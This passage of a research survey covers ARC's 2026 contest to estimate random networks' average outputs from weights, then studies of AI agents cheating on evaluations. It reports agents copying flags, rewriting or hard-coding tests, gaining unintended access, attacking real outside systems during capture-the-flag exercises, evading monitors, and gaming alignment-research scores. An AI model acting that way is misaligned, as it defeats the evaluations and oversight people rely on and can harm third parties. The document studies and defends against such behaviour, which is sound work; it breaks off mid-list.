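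More test cases of this kind could come from the side effects of fine-tuning. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for changes in a model's behaviour that the training data was not meant to produce, so the behaviours to be found are no longer just those the designer planted. A model that hides an aim nobody gave it is still the hardest case to obtain. Pretending to run code and sounding distressed are faults that users can see in the right conversation, so a detector that finds them may still miss a model that is trying to avoid detection.

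## A full case: the 2026 contest to predict a network's average output from its weights

Planted behaviour can leave traces that are easier to find than the behaviour itself. A contest can avoid this by using networks with nothing planted in them. In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, in which entrants predict a network's average output from its random weights. ARC hoped for methods that analyse the weights, but the best published entries in the first round with prize money ran the networks on tens of thousands of inputs and averaged the results.

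### The task and the score

AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the official task page, defines a plain network with $n$ neurons in each of $L$ layers:

$$h^{(0)} = X, \qquad h^{(\ell)} = \max\left(W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)},\, 0\right) \quad \text{for } \ell = 1, \dots, L.$$

The input $X$ is a list of $n$ independent standard normal numbers. Each $W^{(\ell)}$ is an $n \times n$ table of random weights with variance $2/n$, and the maximum replaces every negative entry with zero. Given the weights, an entrant's program has to estimate the average value of every neuron in the last layer,

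$$\mathbb{E}_{X}\left[h^{(L)}(X)\right].$$

No closed formula gives this average, so the organisers approximated it by running each network on a huge number of random inputs. In the two phases with prize money, the score for a network was

$$\text{mean squared error} \times \max\left(0.1,\; \frac{C}{B}\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations the program used and $B$ is the budget. A lower score is better. If a program went over budget, the grader replaced its answer with zeros.

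Phase 1 opened on 18 June with networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the budget was 272 billion operations per network, about 1/15,000 of what the organisers had used to compute the reference answer. One run takes about $2 \times 256^2 \times 32 \approx 4.2$ million operations, so the budget allows roughly 65,000 runs.

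That gives entrants an obvious baseline. One entrant estimated the variance of the output at about 0.0405. Dividing this by 65,000 runs predicts a squared error of $6.2 \times 10^{-7}$. The grader's own reference sampler had an error of $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$. A sampler with 6,500 runs has ten times the error but uses a tenth of the compute, so its score is the same. Entrants who sample can therefore improve their score only by making each run use less compute or provide more information.

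The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) reason for the contest was that a highly intelligent AI system may not be fooled by artificial tests, so running it on many inputs may not show whether it would ever undermine human control. The alternative is to work out the answer from the weights, which is hard even for tiny trained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares ARC's plan for doing this to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random, and each step of training is an inductive step. ARC also thought a contest on trained networks would be harder to design, since entrants could use a lot of computing power beforehand to fit a program that guesses averages from weights.

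Despite the contest's name, the rules allowed any method, including plain sampling. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* justifies this by saying that people should ultimately use whatever works best. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, in line with its matching sampling principle. In December, however, Hilton and colleagues reported a counterexample to a stronger version of that principle.

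### Formulas against samples

The formula-based method is cumulant propagation, Wu and colleagues' estimator, which carries summary statistics through the network one layer at a time.

Suppose the sum entering a neuron is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The neuron's average output is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Z, 0)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

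where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability of a value below the given point. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, the average is 1.083. Similar formulas give the variance of each output and the covariance of each pair. The next layer adds up these outputs with known weights, which gives the means and covariances of the next set of sums, and the procedure repeats.

In the first layer this is exact, because a weighted sum of normal inputs is normal. From the second layer on it is only approximate. A neuron's output is never negative and is often exactly zero, so a sum of such outputs is slightly lopsided. The third cumulant, $\mathbb{E}[(Z-\mu)^3]$, measures this, and dividing it by $\sigma^3$ gives the skewness $g$. To first order, the average output changes by

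$$-\frac{g}{6}\,\mu\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma).$$

With a skewness of 0.1, the neuron in the example averages 1.079 instead of 1.083. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the write-ups on the contest's forum, reports that several entrants got the sign of this kind of correction wrong and concluded that it makes the final answer worse.

Width helps because a sum of many small contributions is closer to normal than a sum of a few. In a wide network the mean and covariance capture nearly everything, and the third cumulant captures most of what remains. But the sampling error for a given number of runs doesn't shrink as the network gets wider.

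The method works less well in deeper networks for two reasons. First, the formulas make a small error in each layer, and in networks with this weight variance the later layers neither damp nor amplify an error in the mean, so the errors accumulate over 32 layers. Second, every layer creates new lopsidedness, which the method has to carry through all the later layers. Doubling the depth doubles the compute needed to run the network, but roughly quadruples the compute needed to propagate third cumulants. According to the survey, the gain from using third cumulants fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. At 32 layers, fourth cumulants used up the memory of a 122-gigabyte machine.

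The entrant who wrote the survey, under the username jamesrahenry, also compared a basic formula method with plain sampling in its final update, *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026). The comparison gave both methods the same amount of compute and covered five widths and seven depths. At 12 layers the formula method was more accurate at every width. Sampling became more accurate before 24 layers at width 64, but only at 48 layers or more at width 1,024. On the Phase 1 networks the two methods were almost equally accurate, with an error ratio of 1.04, and jamesrahenry wondered whether the organisers had chosen the networks' size for that reason.

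However, matching another method at equal compute did not guarantee a tie in the contest, because the scoring rule treated every entry as using at least a tenth of the compute budget. That is enough for about 6,500 runs. At width 256, the basic formula method takes about as much compute as 512 runs, and it could not use the rest.

### Sampling leads Phase 1

In a warm-up round with only 8 layers, the best entries were apparently variants of third-cumulant propagation combined with small learned networks. ARC raised the depth to 32 because its existing algorithms did badly there. It expected this to favour entrants who found something better than basic cumulant propagation, but most of the published progress came from better sampling.

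Team Puffi entered both kinds of method, which makes for an unusually clean comparison. Team Puffi, in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, presented one entry as a mechanistic approach based on the paper by Wu and colleagues and admitted that it did not do great. The team's other entry, built for the score, did 18 times better. These are public scores in units of $10^{-7}$:

| Entry | Method | Score |
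|---|---|---|
| Team Puffi, mechanistic entry | Cumulant propagation with a new fourth-order step | 16.5 |
| *Phase 1 write-up* | Cumulant propagation with fitted corrections | 10.0 |
| Grader's reference | Plain random sampling | 6.5 |
| skye_nygaard | Evenly spread directions | 1.55 |
| Team Puffi, score entry | Evenly spread directions, corrected by formulas | 0.91 |

The second row is from *Phase 1 write-up*, which calibrated a chain of cumulant estimates to keep it stable over 32 layers. Both formula-based entries lost to plain random sampling, which takes a few lines of code.

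Formulas did help when used to correct a sampler's estimates. In its better entry, Team Puffi used them to estimate the averages at layer 9 and compared these with the averages from its own runs. The difference roughly showed how unrepresentative the runs had been up to that layer. The team predicted how this would affect the last layer and subtracted three quarters of the predicted effect, which lowered the final error by 17.6%.

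This covers only the published entries. One write-up reports that 864 of the 1,405 graded submissions it checked scored better than its own, and that nearly all of those 864 were undocumented. Entrants who hoped to win on score had good reason not to publish their methods.

### 66,048 directions

The most successful published samplers replaced random inputs with a fixed list of directions. They relied on a peculiarity of these networks: doubling the input doubles every output. An input's length therefore only scales the result, and

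$$\mathbb{E}[h(X)] = \mathbb{E}[\lVert X \rVert] \cdot \mathbb{E}[h(U)],$$

where $U$ is a random direction. The average length is known exactly and is about 15.98 when $n$ is 256. All that remains is to average over directions, which means over points on a sphere.

Random points on a sphere clump together in some places and leave gaps in others. In two dimensions, we can avoid this by using the four directions along the axes and the four halfway between them. For example, the function that equals the horizontal coordinate where it is positive, and zero elsewhere, has a true average of $1/\pi \approx 0.318$ over the circle. The eight evenly spread directions give 0.302, an error of 0.017, while eight random directions typically give an error of about 0.14.

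In 256 dimensions, a set of perpendicular axes, called a frame, gives 512 directions because each axis points two ways. Entrants used a Kerdock design, which supplies 129 frames, or $129 \times 512 = 66{,}048$ directions. Each direction has an inner product of exactly $\pm 1/16$ with every direction in the other frames, so it is as far as possible from all of them. The advantage over random points is much smaller than on the circle. Team Puffi found that random sampling had 2.36 times the error of 128 of these frames.

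skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reported a score 4.2 times better than the plain sampling reference. Part of that came from cheaper arithmetic. Because the frames are so regular, a program can evaluate the first layer with additions and subtractions in place of a full matrix product, and a fast algorithm for multiplying matrices reduces the cost of later layers. Another entrant independently built the identical set of directions, and at least four did so by the end of the phase.

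Two entrants proved theorems about this list of points. One, kaileh57, showed that in an idealised model of very wide networks, no other fixed list of the same size with non-negative weights can improve on it by more than 0.0233%. The other, ely2sh, noticed that a commonly used version had only 128 of the 129 frames. Adding the missing frame makes the list average all polynomials up to degree 5 exactly. This exactness was supposed to explain why the list worked, but ely2sh found that adding the frame lowered the error by less than 1%, and proved that the constant inner product between frames matters instead. Team Puffi had measured a 19% improvement from adding the same frame, and jamesrahenry left the two teams to settle the disagreement.

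These mathematical results are real, but they are about spheres and the general behaviour of wide networks. The list of directions is the same for every network, so an entrant can write it down before seeing any weights. The method then runs the network and averages its outputs, like the quasi-Monte Carlo methods that beat random sampling without being mechanistic. The shortcut is legitimate because the rules explicitly allowed it. ARC had known that sampling was possible but overestimated how well the alternative would do at this depth.

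### Testing the ceiling of a method

Supporters of a losing method can always say that a better version would have won. An entrant called trim_qewas found a way to test this, which was to replace one of a working estimator's internal quantities with its true value and measure the new score. This was possible because anyone could compute the true values for test networks by brute force. If the score is still poor with the true value, there is no point in estimating that quantity more accurately.

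With the true mean and covariance in every layer, the formula-based method would have scored $5.5 \times 10^{-8}$, about fifth place at the time. With each neuron's true skewness and its fourth-order counterpart as well, it would have scored $8.2 \times 10^{-9}$, at best tying for second place. A competitor, keenanpepper, had instead trained a program on about half a million random networks to do the propagation, then also supplied it with true means and covariances. It beat sampling by a factor of only 1.4 to 2 on the contest's score.

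The test has a weakness that trim_qewas also measured. In a carefully tuned estimator, errors can cancel one another, so correcting one value can make the answer worse. Supplying the true variances made one estimator's answer 8.5 times worse. The test's result is therefore an upper limit only for ideas that work by making the quantity more accurate. One entrant cut the error of a basic formula method to about a third by multiplying the final answer by 0.992. Another entrant later independently found nearly the same constant, and nobody has been able to derive it.

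Andrei Bulzan used the same kind of test on the sampling side and found a large possible gain, where the other test had found a limit. Each of the 129 frames gives its own estimate, and the standard method averages them equally. Choosing the averaging weights for each network after looking at the true answer removes 96% of the error, and 82% of that improvement remains when the weights are chosen on some outputs and tested on others. But the information an entrant is allowed to use was almost useless for choosing these weights. The correction based on it was nearly at right angles to the correct one and removed about 1% of the error.

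### The meter, the public networks and two removed entries

The score depended on counting operations, so AIcrowd supplied a library called flopscope that counted each one against an entrant's budget. ARC warned at the outset that the counter was "definitely hackable" and made entrants responsible for not hacking it. One entrant, mliston, found that when arrays were large enough, flopscope counted only the multiplications in a certain matrix operation and not the additions, which roughly doubled the effective budget. mliston had used this in an entry that ranked about eleventh, then disclosed the bug, declared that score invalid and did not select the entry for the final evaluation. Another entrant had audited the standard operations and found no way to cheat the counter, because the audit didn't include arrays that large.

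Other entrants tuned their programs to the 50 networks behind the public scores. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to a submission whose number of operations was the same on every hidden network but varied across the public ones, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The organisers replied that they ran every submission on 50 public and 50 hidden networks to watch for this, and that neither set would decide the prizes. After the phase, each team could choose up to two submissions, and AIcrowd would run them on newly generated networks.

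The public networks were also unusually easy. keenanpepper drew 20,000 random sets of 50 from the larger public collection, and only 0.19% were as easy as the official set. An entrant's public score could therefore be too good even without deliberate tuning. On one team, GPT 5.5 had begun fitting its solution to the public test cases, and another language model caught this when checking its work.

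For much of the phase, the top scores on the public ranking were unexplained. Two entries reached $9.5 \times 10^{-11}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{-9}$, up to a thousand times better than the published methods could explain. Their errors were approaching the random error in the reference answers. At that level, a program might be matching the grader's particular random draw instead of the true average. Entrants checked several possible explanations, including better formulas, better sampling and memorised public answers, but none was sufficient.

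AIcrowd then rescored the public entries, and both disappeared from the ranking while almost every other score stayed the same. One of the two entrants reappeared with an ordinary score of $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$. As jamesrahenry pointed out, the entries were removed without explanation, so it remains unclear whether they had exploited the meter, the reference answers or something else.

After the removal, the best remaining score was $1.8 \times 10^{-8}$. A method that perfectly tracked every quantity in the fullest version of the ceiling test would have beaten that score by a factor of two, so jamesrahenry's claim in a blog post that even a perfect formula-based method would have lost Phase 1 no longer holds. The formulas lost because nobody could make them accurate enough over 32 layers. The remaining leader hadn't published a method by then either. Its entry used about as much compute as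 the evenly spread directions, and its error was about five times lower. That is close to the improvement Bulzan got by choosing the weights with knowledge of the answer, and jamesrahenry suspected that the leader had found a legitimate way to choose them.

### Wider, shallower and stricter

For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks:

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
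| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Weights | 0.5 million | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Runs the budget pays for | about 65,000 | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that the organisers chose a wider, shallower network to make methods in the style of cumulant propagation more competitive, because variations of sampling had tended to do best in Phase 1. They still expected 16 layers to challenge these methods.

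The rules on computing became much stricter. In Phase 1, a program could do arithmetic outside flopscope, with a penalty for each second it took. In Phase 2, all arithmetic had to go through flopscope, and the rest of the program had 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping. The rules banned compiled code, threads and several other devices by name, as well as any other mechanism that had the same effect, so entrants couldn't claim a loophole by finding a device that wasn't listed. A program could also be disqualified for using the 0.4 seconds for serious arithmetic, even if it stayed within the limit.

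Formula-based methods did far better on the new networks. On 10 September, five weeks before submissions closed, 504aldo was ranked tenth of 139 and published a complete method in *Everything we tried*. Pure sampling now scored about $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$. ARC's example program, which tracks only means and covariances, scored $3.9 \times 10^{-7}$. 504aldo's method also used third cumulants and an approximation to the fourth, and scored $5.4 \times 10^{-9}$, more than 200 times better than sampling.

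504aldo first had to shrink the calculation, because the published third-cumulant algorithm would have used 3.7 times the budget. That algorithm stores the lopsidedness that each layer creates as a separate contribution and carries each one forward through the rest of the network. Keeping only the four most recent contributions made the error nearly 50 times larger, so even the oldest ones matter. But contributions become simpler as they pass through more layers, so 504aldo could compress the old ones into a shared lower-dimensional space with little loss.

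Tracking the fourth cumulants took too much computation. 504aldo noticed that the main part of the information they supply was nearly proportional to the covariances, which the program already had, with a single constant for each layer. Reconstructing that part from the covariances halved the error with no extra computation. Why the two should be proportional is an open question. Another entrant tested the claim and found that the relation almost vanished in the deeper layers. The two entrants had measured different quantities, and 504aldo's post had mixed up the values before and after the neurons' cut-off at zero. 504aldo then corrected the post. The best evidence for the approximation is that the final error stays close to that of the exact calculation, which takes much more computation.

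Sampling no longer helped, even when combined with the formulas. 504aldo calculated that to improve on the formulas alone, a hybrid would need to reduce the variance of its samples by a factor of 33 to 300, but the best achievable reduction was a factor of 1.5. The leaders did better than 504aldo. marius_binner, who had asked about overfitting in Phase 1, had a slightly lower error using about 16% of the budget, compared with 504aldo's 25%. 504aldo could not work out how, and guessed that the leading methods represented the third cumulants in an entirely different way.

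ARC had switched the contest to a network shape for which its theory already favoured formulas, so their success there is little evidence about deep, narrow networks. For networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width, ARC still lists matching sampling as an open problem. But the redesign made the score more useful. In Phase 1, an entrant could greatly improve a formula-based method and still rank below everyone who sampled well. In Phase 2, each such improvement moved the entrant up the ranking, so entrants had a reason to keep looking for the kind of idea ARC wanted.

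All these ranks come from the public scores, which do not decide the prizes. When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still running the Phase 1 finalists on new networks. For Phase 2, it planned to fix reported billing errors and rescore the affected entries before teams chose their finalists. Submissions closed on 17 October, and one entrant wrote on the forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November. As of 5 December 2026, no official results or prize winners appear to have been published for either phase.

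### A prize for ideas

First place on score was worth $25,000 in Phase 1 and $50,000 in Phase 2. ARC set aside a further $10,000 and $20,000 for the two phases, to award at its discretion for the best algorithmic contribution. Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) describes the winner as the method that most improves ARC's understanding of how to estimate the average outputs of random networks from their weights. ARC is less interested in methods that depend heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants, careful performance optimisation or indecipherable code from a language model. A clever sampling method can still interest ARC if it relies on a new observation about the networks' structure.

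Each thing on that list can improve a score. The unexplained factor of 0.992 is a tuned constant. After 504aldo's method reached its final accuracy, switching to arithmetic that took less compute was enough to nearly halve its score again. Another entrant copied the published code and changed one setting, the size of the smallest blocks in a fast matrix multiplication, from 32 to 8. The score improved by 3.5% and the entrant gained 14 places, while the error stayed the same to three digits.

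Team Puffi's mechanistic entry in Phase 1 shows the opposite case. It rebuilt the fourth cumulants in each layer from how the covariances respond to a few disturbances. Its error was 77% lower than that of ordinary third-cumulant propagation and 48% lower than that of a full fourth-order version, with about a 200th of the latter's computation. It still scored worse than plain sampling. A few weeks later, on networks of a different shape, 504aldo's simpler way of rebuilding fourth-order information from the covariances halved the error of a method that reached the top ten. An organiser who looked only at the Phase 1 score would have had no reason to read about Team Puffi's idea.

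The prize also gives entrants a reason to publish, because to be eligible they must describe a graded submission in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. ARC will use its own judgement to pick the winner. It expects to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries, and then intends to choose the one in which new mechanistic ideas brought the largest improvement over known methods.

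To judge that, ARC needs to know which part of a program produced the improvement, and the author may be wrong about it. For example, keenanpepper's trained program was designed around a learned component that used 61% of its compute. When keenanpepper deleted the component after the entry was finished, the predictions changed only in the fifth significant figure. Language models wrote much of the code and many of the explanations, so ARC asks entrants to label any explanation they haven't checked, and may skip a submission that makes dubious claims without hedging.

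## When the solver is an AI agent: capture-the-flag exercises and automated research

People chose what to submit to ARC's estimation contest, even when language models had written the code, but in many security tests an AI agent does the whole task. An agent is a language model that can run commands, read the results and decide what to do next, sometimes for hours. Researchers often test agents with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system or analyze a file to find a secret string, called the flag. Producing the flag counts as proof of success.

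A flag is a convenient test of success because a program can check it with a single comparison, there is no partial credit, and guessing rarely works. A flag of 20 random lower-case letters has about $2 \times 10^{28}$ possible values, though flags made of readable words should be easier to guess. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old test records and found that all 14 models had tried to guess flags on Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from human competitions, and that no guess had been right.

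But a correct flag shows only that the agent has the flag. It may have carried out the attack, found the flag in a file the designer forgot to remove, copied it from a published walkthrough, or remembered it from its training data. A score alone doesn't show how it was achieved either, which is why outsiders never learned how the two entries that AIcrowd removed from ARC's contest had done so well.

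### Where the flags came from

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), Milner, Shao and colleagues examined the records of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 exercises. For each attempt, they found the step where the flag first appeared and checked whether a real attack on the target had come before it. Of the 1,056 flags the agents recovered, 72.9% followed an attack. For another 10.9%, the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning, and a person confirmed the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither a preceding attack nor a confirmed derivation.

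In 151 cases in that last group, the environment had exposed the flag, while only 17 involved memory or an outside source. Writing new exercises to keep answers out of the training data would therefore not prevent most of these cases.

The success rate can't show which exercises are faulty. On two exercises, all six models got the flag without carrying out the intended attack. One of these exposed its flag directly, but on the other, every model had validly derived the answer. Milner and colleagues also tried a quick detector that looked only at the command that produced the flag. It raised an alarm for 28.2% of the flags that followed an attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it couldn't distinguish between them. The same command can be used to analyze a program legitimately or to read a leaked flag, depending on what the agent did before.

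Milner and colleagues used language models for most of the judgements about whole records, so the 16.2% figure is approximate. Security researchers rechecked about a tenth of the sample and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that the agent had not demonstrated one.

CAISI had done a similar search in 2025. In its report, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the designer implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They distinguish solution contamination, where the agent gets hold of the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. They counted these successful cases:

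| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code just for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known vulnerabilities) | Crashed the server without using the vulnerability | 4.8% |

The Cybench figure comes from three runs of GPT-5 and one of o3, both OpenAI models. CAISI called all the shares lower bounds. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, it also conceded that it had never told the models not to look up flags or walkthroughs, so the agents on Cybench were using a loophole that CAISI had left open.

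Later studies found much more cheating. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that giving an agent web access raised its success rate on one benchmark from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag outright.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models web access and 23 medium-difficulty Cybench exercises. They ran every model under three conditions: with no rule about cheating, with a plain rule against looking up or reading out the answer, and with a stern rule that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

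| Instruction | Passes | Clean passes | Passes with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 210 | 132 | 78 |
| Plain rule | 204 | 174 | 30 |
| Stern rule | 185 | 174 | 11 |

Kouremetis and colleagues found that, without a rule, agents passed and cheated in 15% of all runs, compared with CAISI's 0.3%. They tested mostly newer models, with built-in search tools, and counted any pass in which the agent cheated at some point. CAISI counted only solutions that depended on cheating.

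Judging by the table, subtracting the cheated passes underestimates a model's real ability. The number of clean passes rose by about a third when the researchers added the plain rule, even though a failed run left one model out of that row. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 exercises with no rule, only 8 of them cleanly. Under the plain rule it passed 20, all cleanly, so it had apparently been looking up answers to exercises it could solve. A cheated pass therefore doesn't show whether the model could have solved the exercise, and finding out requires running the exercise again with the shortcut forbidden or blocked.

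Eight models still passed by cheating under the stern rule, and the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure.

### When the exercise is broken

Milner and colleagues describe in detail two shortcuts that agents took after being unable to reach their targets. One agent called the exercise well known and produced the flag from memory, and the other found the organisers' published solution. Some of the most serious cases on record also began with a fault in the exercise.

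OpenAI (2024) described an early case in the safety report that accompanied o1-preview. The software meant to host an exercise had failed to start, and a separate misconfiguration let the model reach the system that managed all the exercises. After briefly trying to repair the fault, the model started a new copy of the exercise with an instruction to print the flag. OpenAI considered this harmless and within the range of ordinary system administration, but noted that the model had responded to an impossible goal by acquiring more access than anyone intended. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that it had not seen such behaviour from the final version of o1 on its security tasks.

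By 2026, a model had tried to get into the test systems of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute had accidentally given it an exercise that nobody could solve. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get in, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed. All five models in the institute's analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

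In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises. One outside partner had built all the exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in scope.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and attacked that. An internal research model attacked outside systems but stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to abort the task, but the abort command didn't work. It tried to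 give up seven more times before the run ended, and between those attempts it broke into somebody else's machine.

Anthropic at first described these as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later decided it had relied too much on what the models wrote. When it showed the same evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the preceding work, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task.

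Stating the exercise's scope would probably have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 run with changes to the model's input. In the unmodified version, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding a record that the company had existed for years barely changed this (67%). Adding a banner that forbade access cut it to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions only read pages or data. An explicit prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise.

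Anthropic has added a security exercise, set on a simulated internet, that gives mixed signs of whether it is real and in which a model can reach the flag only by leaving the permitted area. None of its earlier tests had included such an exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, respectively. These rates are better evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually reckless than of how often any of these models would attack a real system. An AI auditor actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake.

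### Impossible tasks as a control

An exercise with no legitimate solution makes shortcuts easy to detect, because any agent that passes must have taken one. Normally, someone has to read the record to learn how the agent succeeded.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds such tasks from two existing sets of programming problems. Each problem comes with a description and tests that the finished program must pass. The researchers had a language model alter the tests to contradict the description. For example, if the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, an altered test might require it to report that 7 is not prime. In the "one-off" version, they changed a single expected answer. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one, so that no ordinary program could pass both.

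Agents had instructions to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to modify the tests. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on bugs in real software and 54% of the conflicting ones. On short, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks. Some agents rewrote the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test's input and returned the answer needed to pass, counted how often the test had called the code and changed the answer the second time, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

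Small changes to the setup had large effects on how often models cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the short conflicting problems with loose instructions and 1% with the strictest ones. On the larger conflicting tasks, letting agents stop and ask for human help lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1's. A cheating rate on impossible tasks therefore depends on the setup as well as the model. It also can't be used to correct the same model's score on ordinary tasks, because a model may cheat often on impossible tasks but seldom when honest work would succeed.

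Known cheats are also useful for testing monitors. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to read the agents' records and spot the cheating. The monitors caught 86–89% of cases on the short problems but only 42–65% on the larger ones. In one case a monitor missed, the agent had justified satisfying a faulty test as "backward compatibility", the practice of keeping old features working.

The control works only if the altered tests can't be passed without cheating. For the larger tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the known correct solution and an empty one against each altered test, and discarded the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't do the same for the short problems, which had no standard solutions. When they hid the tests from the agents, a few attempts still passed, mostly because the agent had written unusually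 accommodating code, which is hard to call cheating.

Some of the tasks were broken in the opposite direction. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the benchmark and left out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the altered test file was defective. Some files did not compile. The original check would have kept these, since a file that doesn't compile fails with both the correct solution and the empty one. But such a file also fails with a hard-coded answer, so these tasks can make agents look more honest than they are. A designer could catch the defect by writing a cheat for each task and confirming that it passes.

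Researchers now use impossible tasks to study what leads agents to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on ImpossibleBench problems. Every agent could write "ABORT" and explain why, which gave honest agents an option other than failing. *The Troy Moment* (2026) keeps the impossible task fixed and varies what agents learn from other agents or from people who claim authority.

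*BAITBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents cheat when they have an honest option, which impossible tasks cannot show. It plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks that an agent can also do properly. Across seven leading agents, judges classified 57.1% of runs as cheating, and instructions that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid. Because an agent can pass these tasks honestly, a pass does not prove cheating as it would on an impossible task, so somebody has to judge each run.

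Anthropic also trains models on impossible tasks. It takes an ordinary task, adds a real obstacle, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

### Agents set to do alignment research

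AI systems can also work on alignment problems. When the result is a proof, like the counterexample to ARC's conjecture, a proof checker can confirm it regardless of how the model found it. But most alignment experiments produce only a score, and an agent may find a way to raise the score without doing the research.

*Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to audit a list of financial transactions. A checking program rejected the agent's report for containing too few anomalies. The agent then lowered the threshold for an anomalous payment from 10,000 to 1,000. When a bug kept the reported total at zero, the agent manually changed the total to 5, and the report passed. It later fixed the bug but kept the new threshold. The case came from a public call for examples of misbehaviour. Contributors could refine their prompts until an agent misbehaved,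 so the case doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

In an April 2026 Anthropic experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of AI agents an open problem in alignment: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled examples for one with 4 billion, for instance by choosing the better of two chat responses.

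The score was the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}},$$

where each term is a result on held-out test data. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels 80% of the time. A student that reaches 70% then has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on the chat data and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. One of their ideas, which scored 0.75, was to train only on the half of the examples whose weak labels were most consistent with how similar the examples were according to the strong model. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the agents' successful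 ideas to fail.

The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, although the researchers had worked hard to prevent it. They had removed all the labels from the agents' computers, and had balanced right and wrong answers at every difficulty level so that difficulty wouldn't give the answer away. The agents found four ways around these precautions:

- **Patterns in the data.** On mathematics problems, the most common answer was often the correct one. On programming problems, the agents grouped the solutions by which language model had probably written them, then worked out which groups were more often right.
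- **Running the code.** The agents wrote and ran tests for the programs they were supposed to judge, which gave them the labels without help from either the weak teacher or the strong student.
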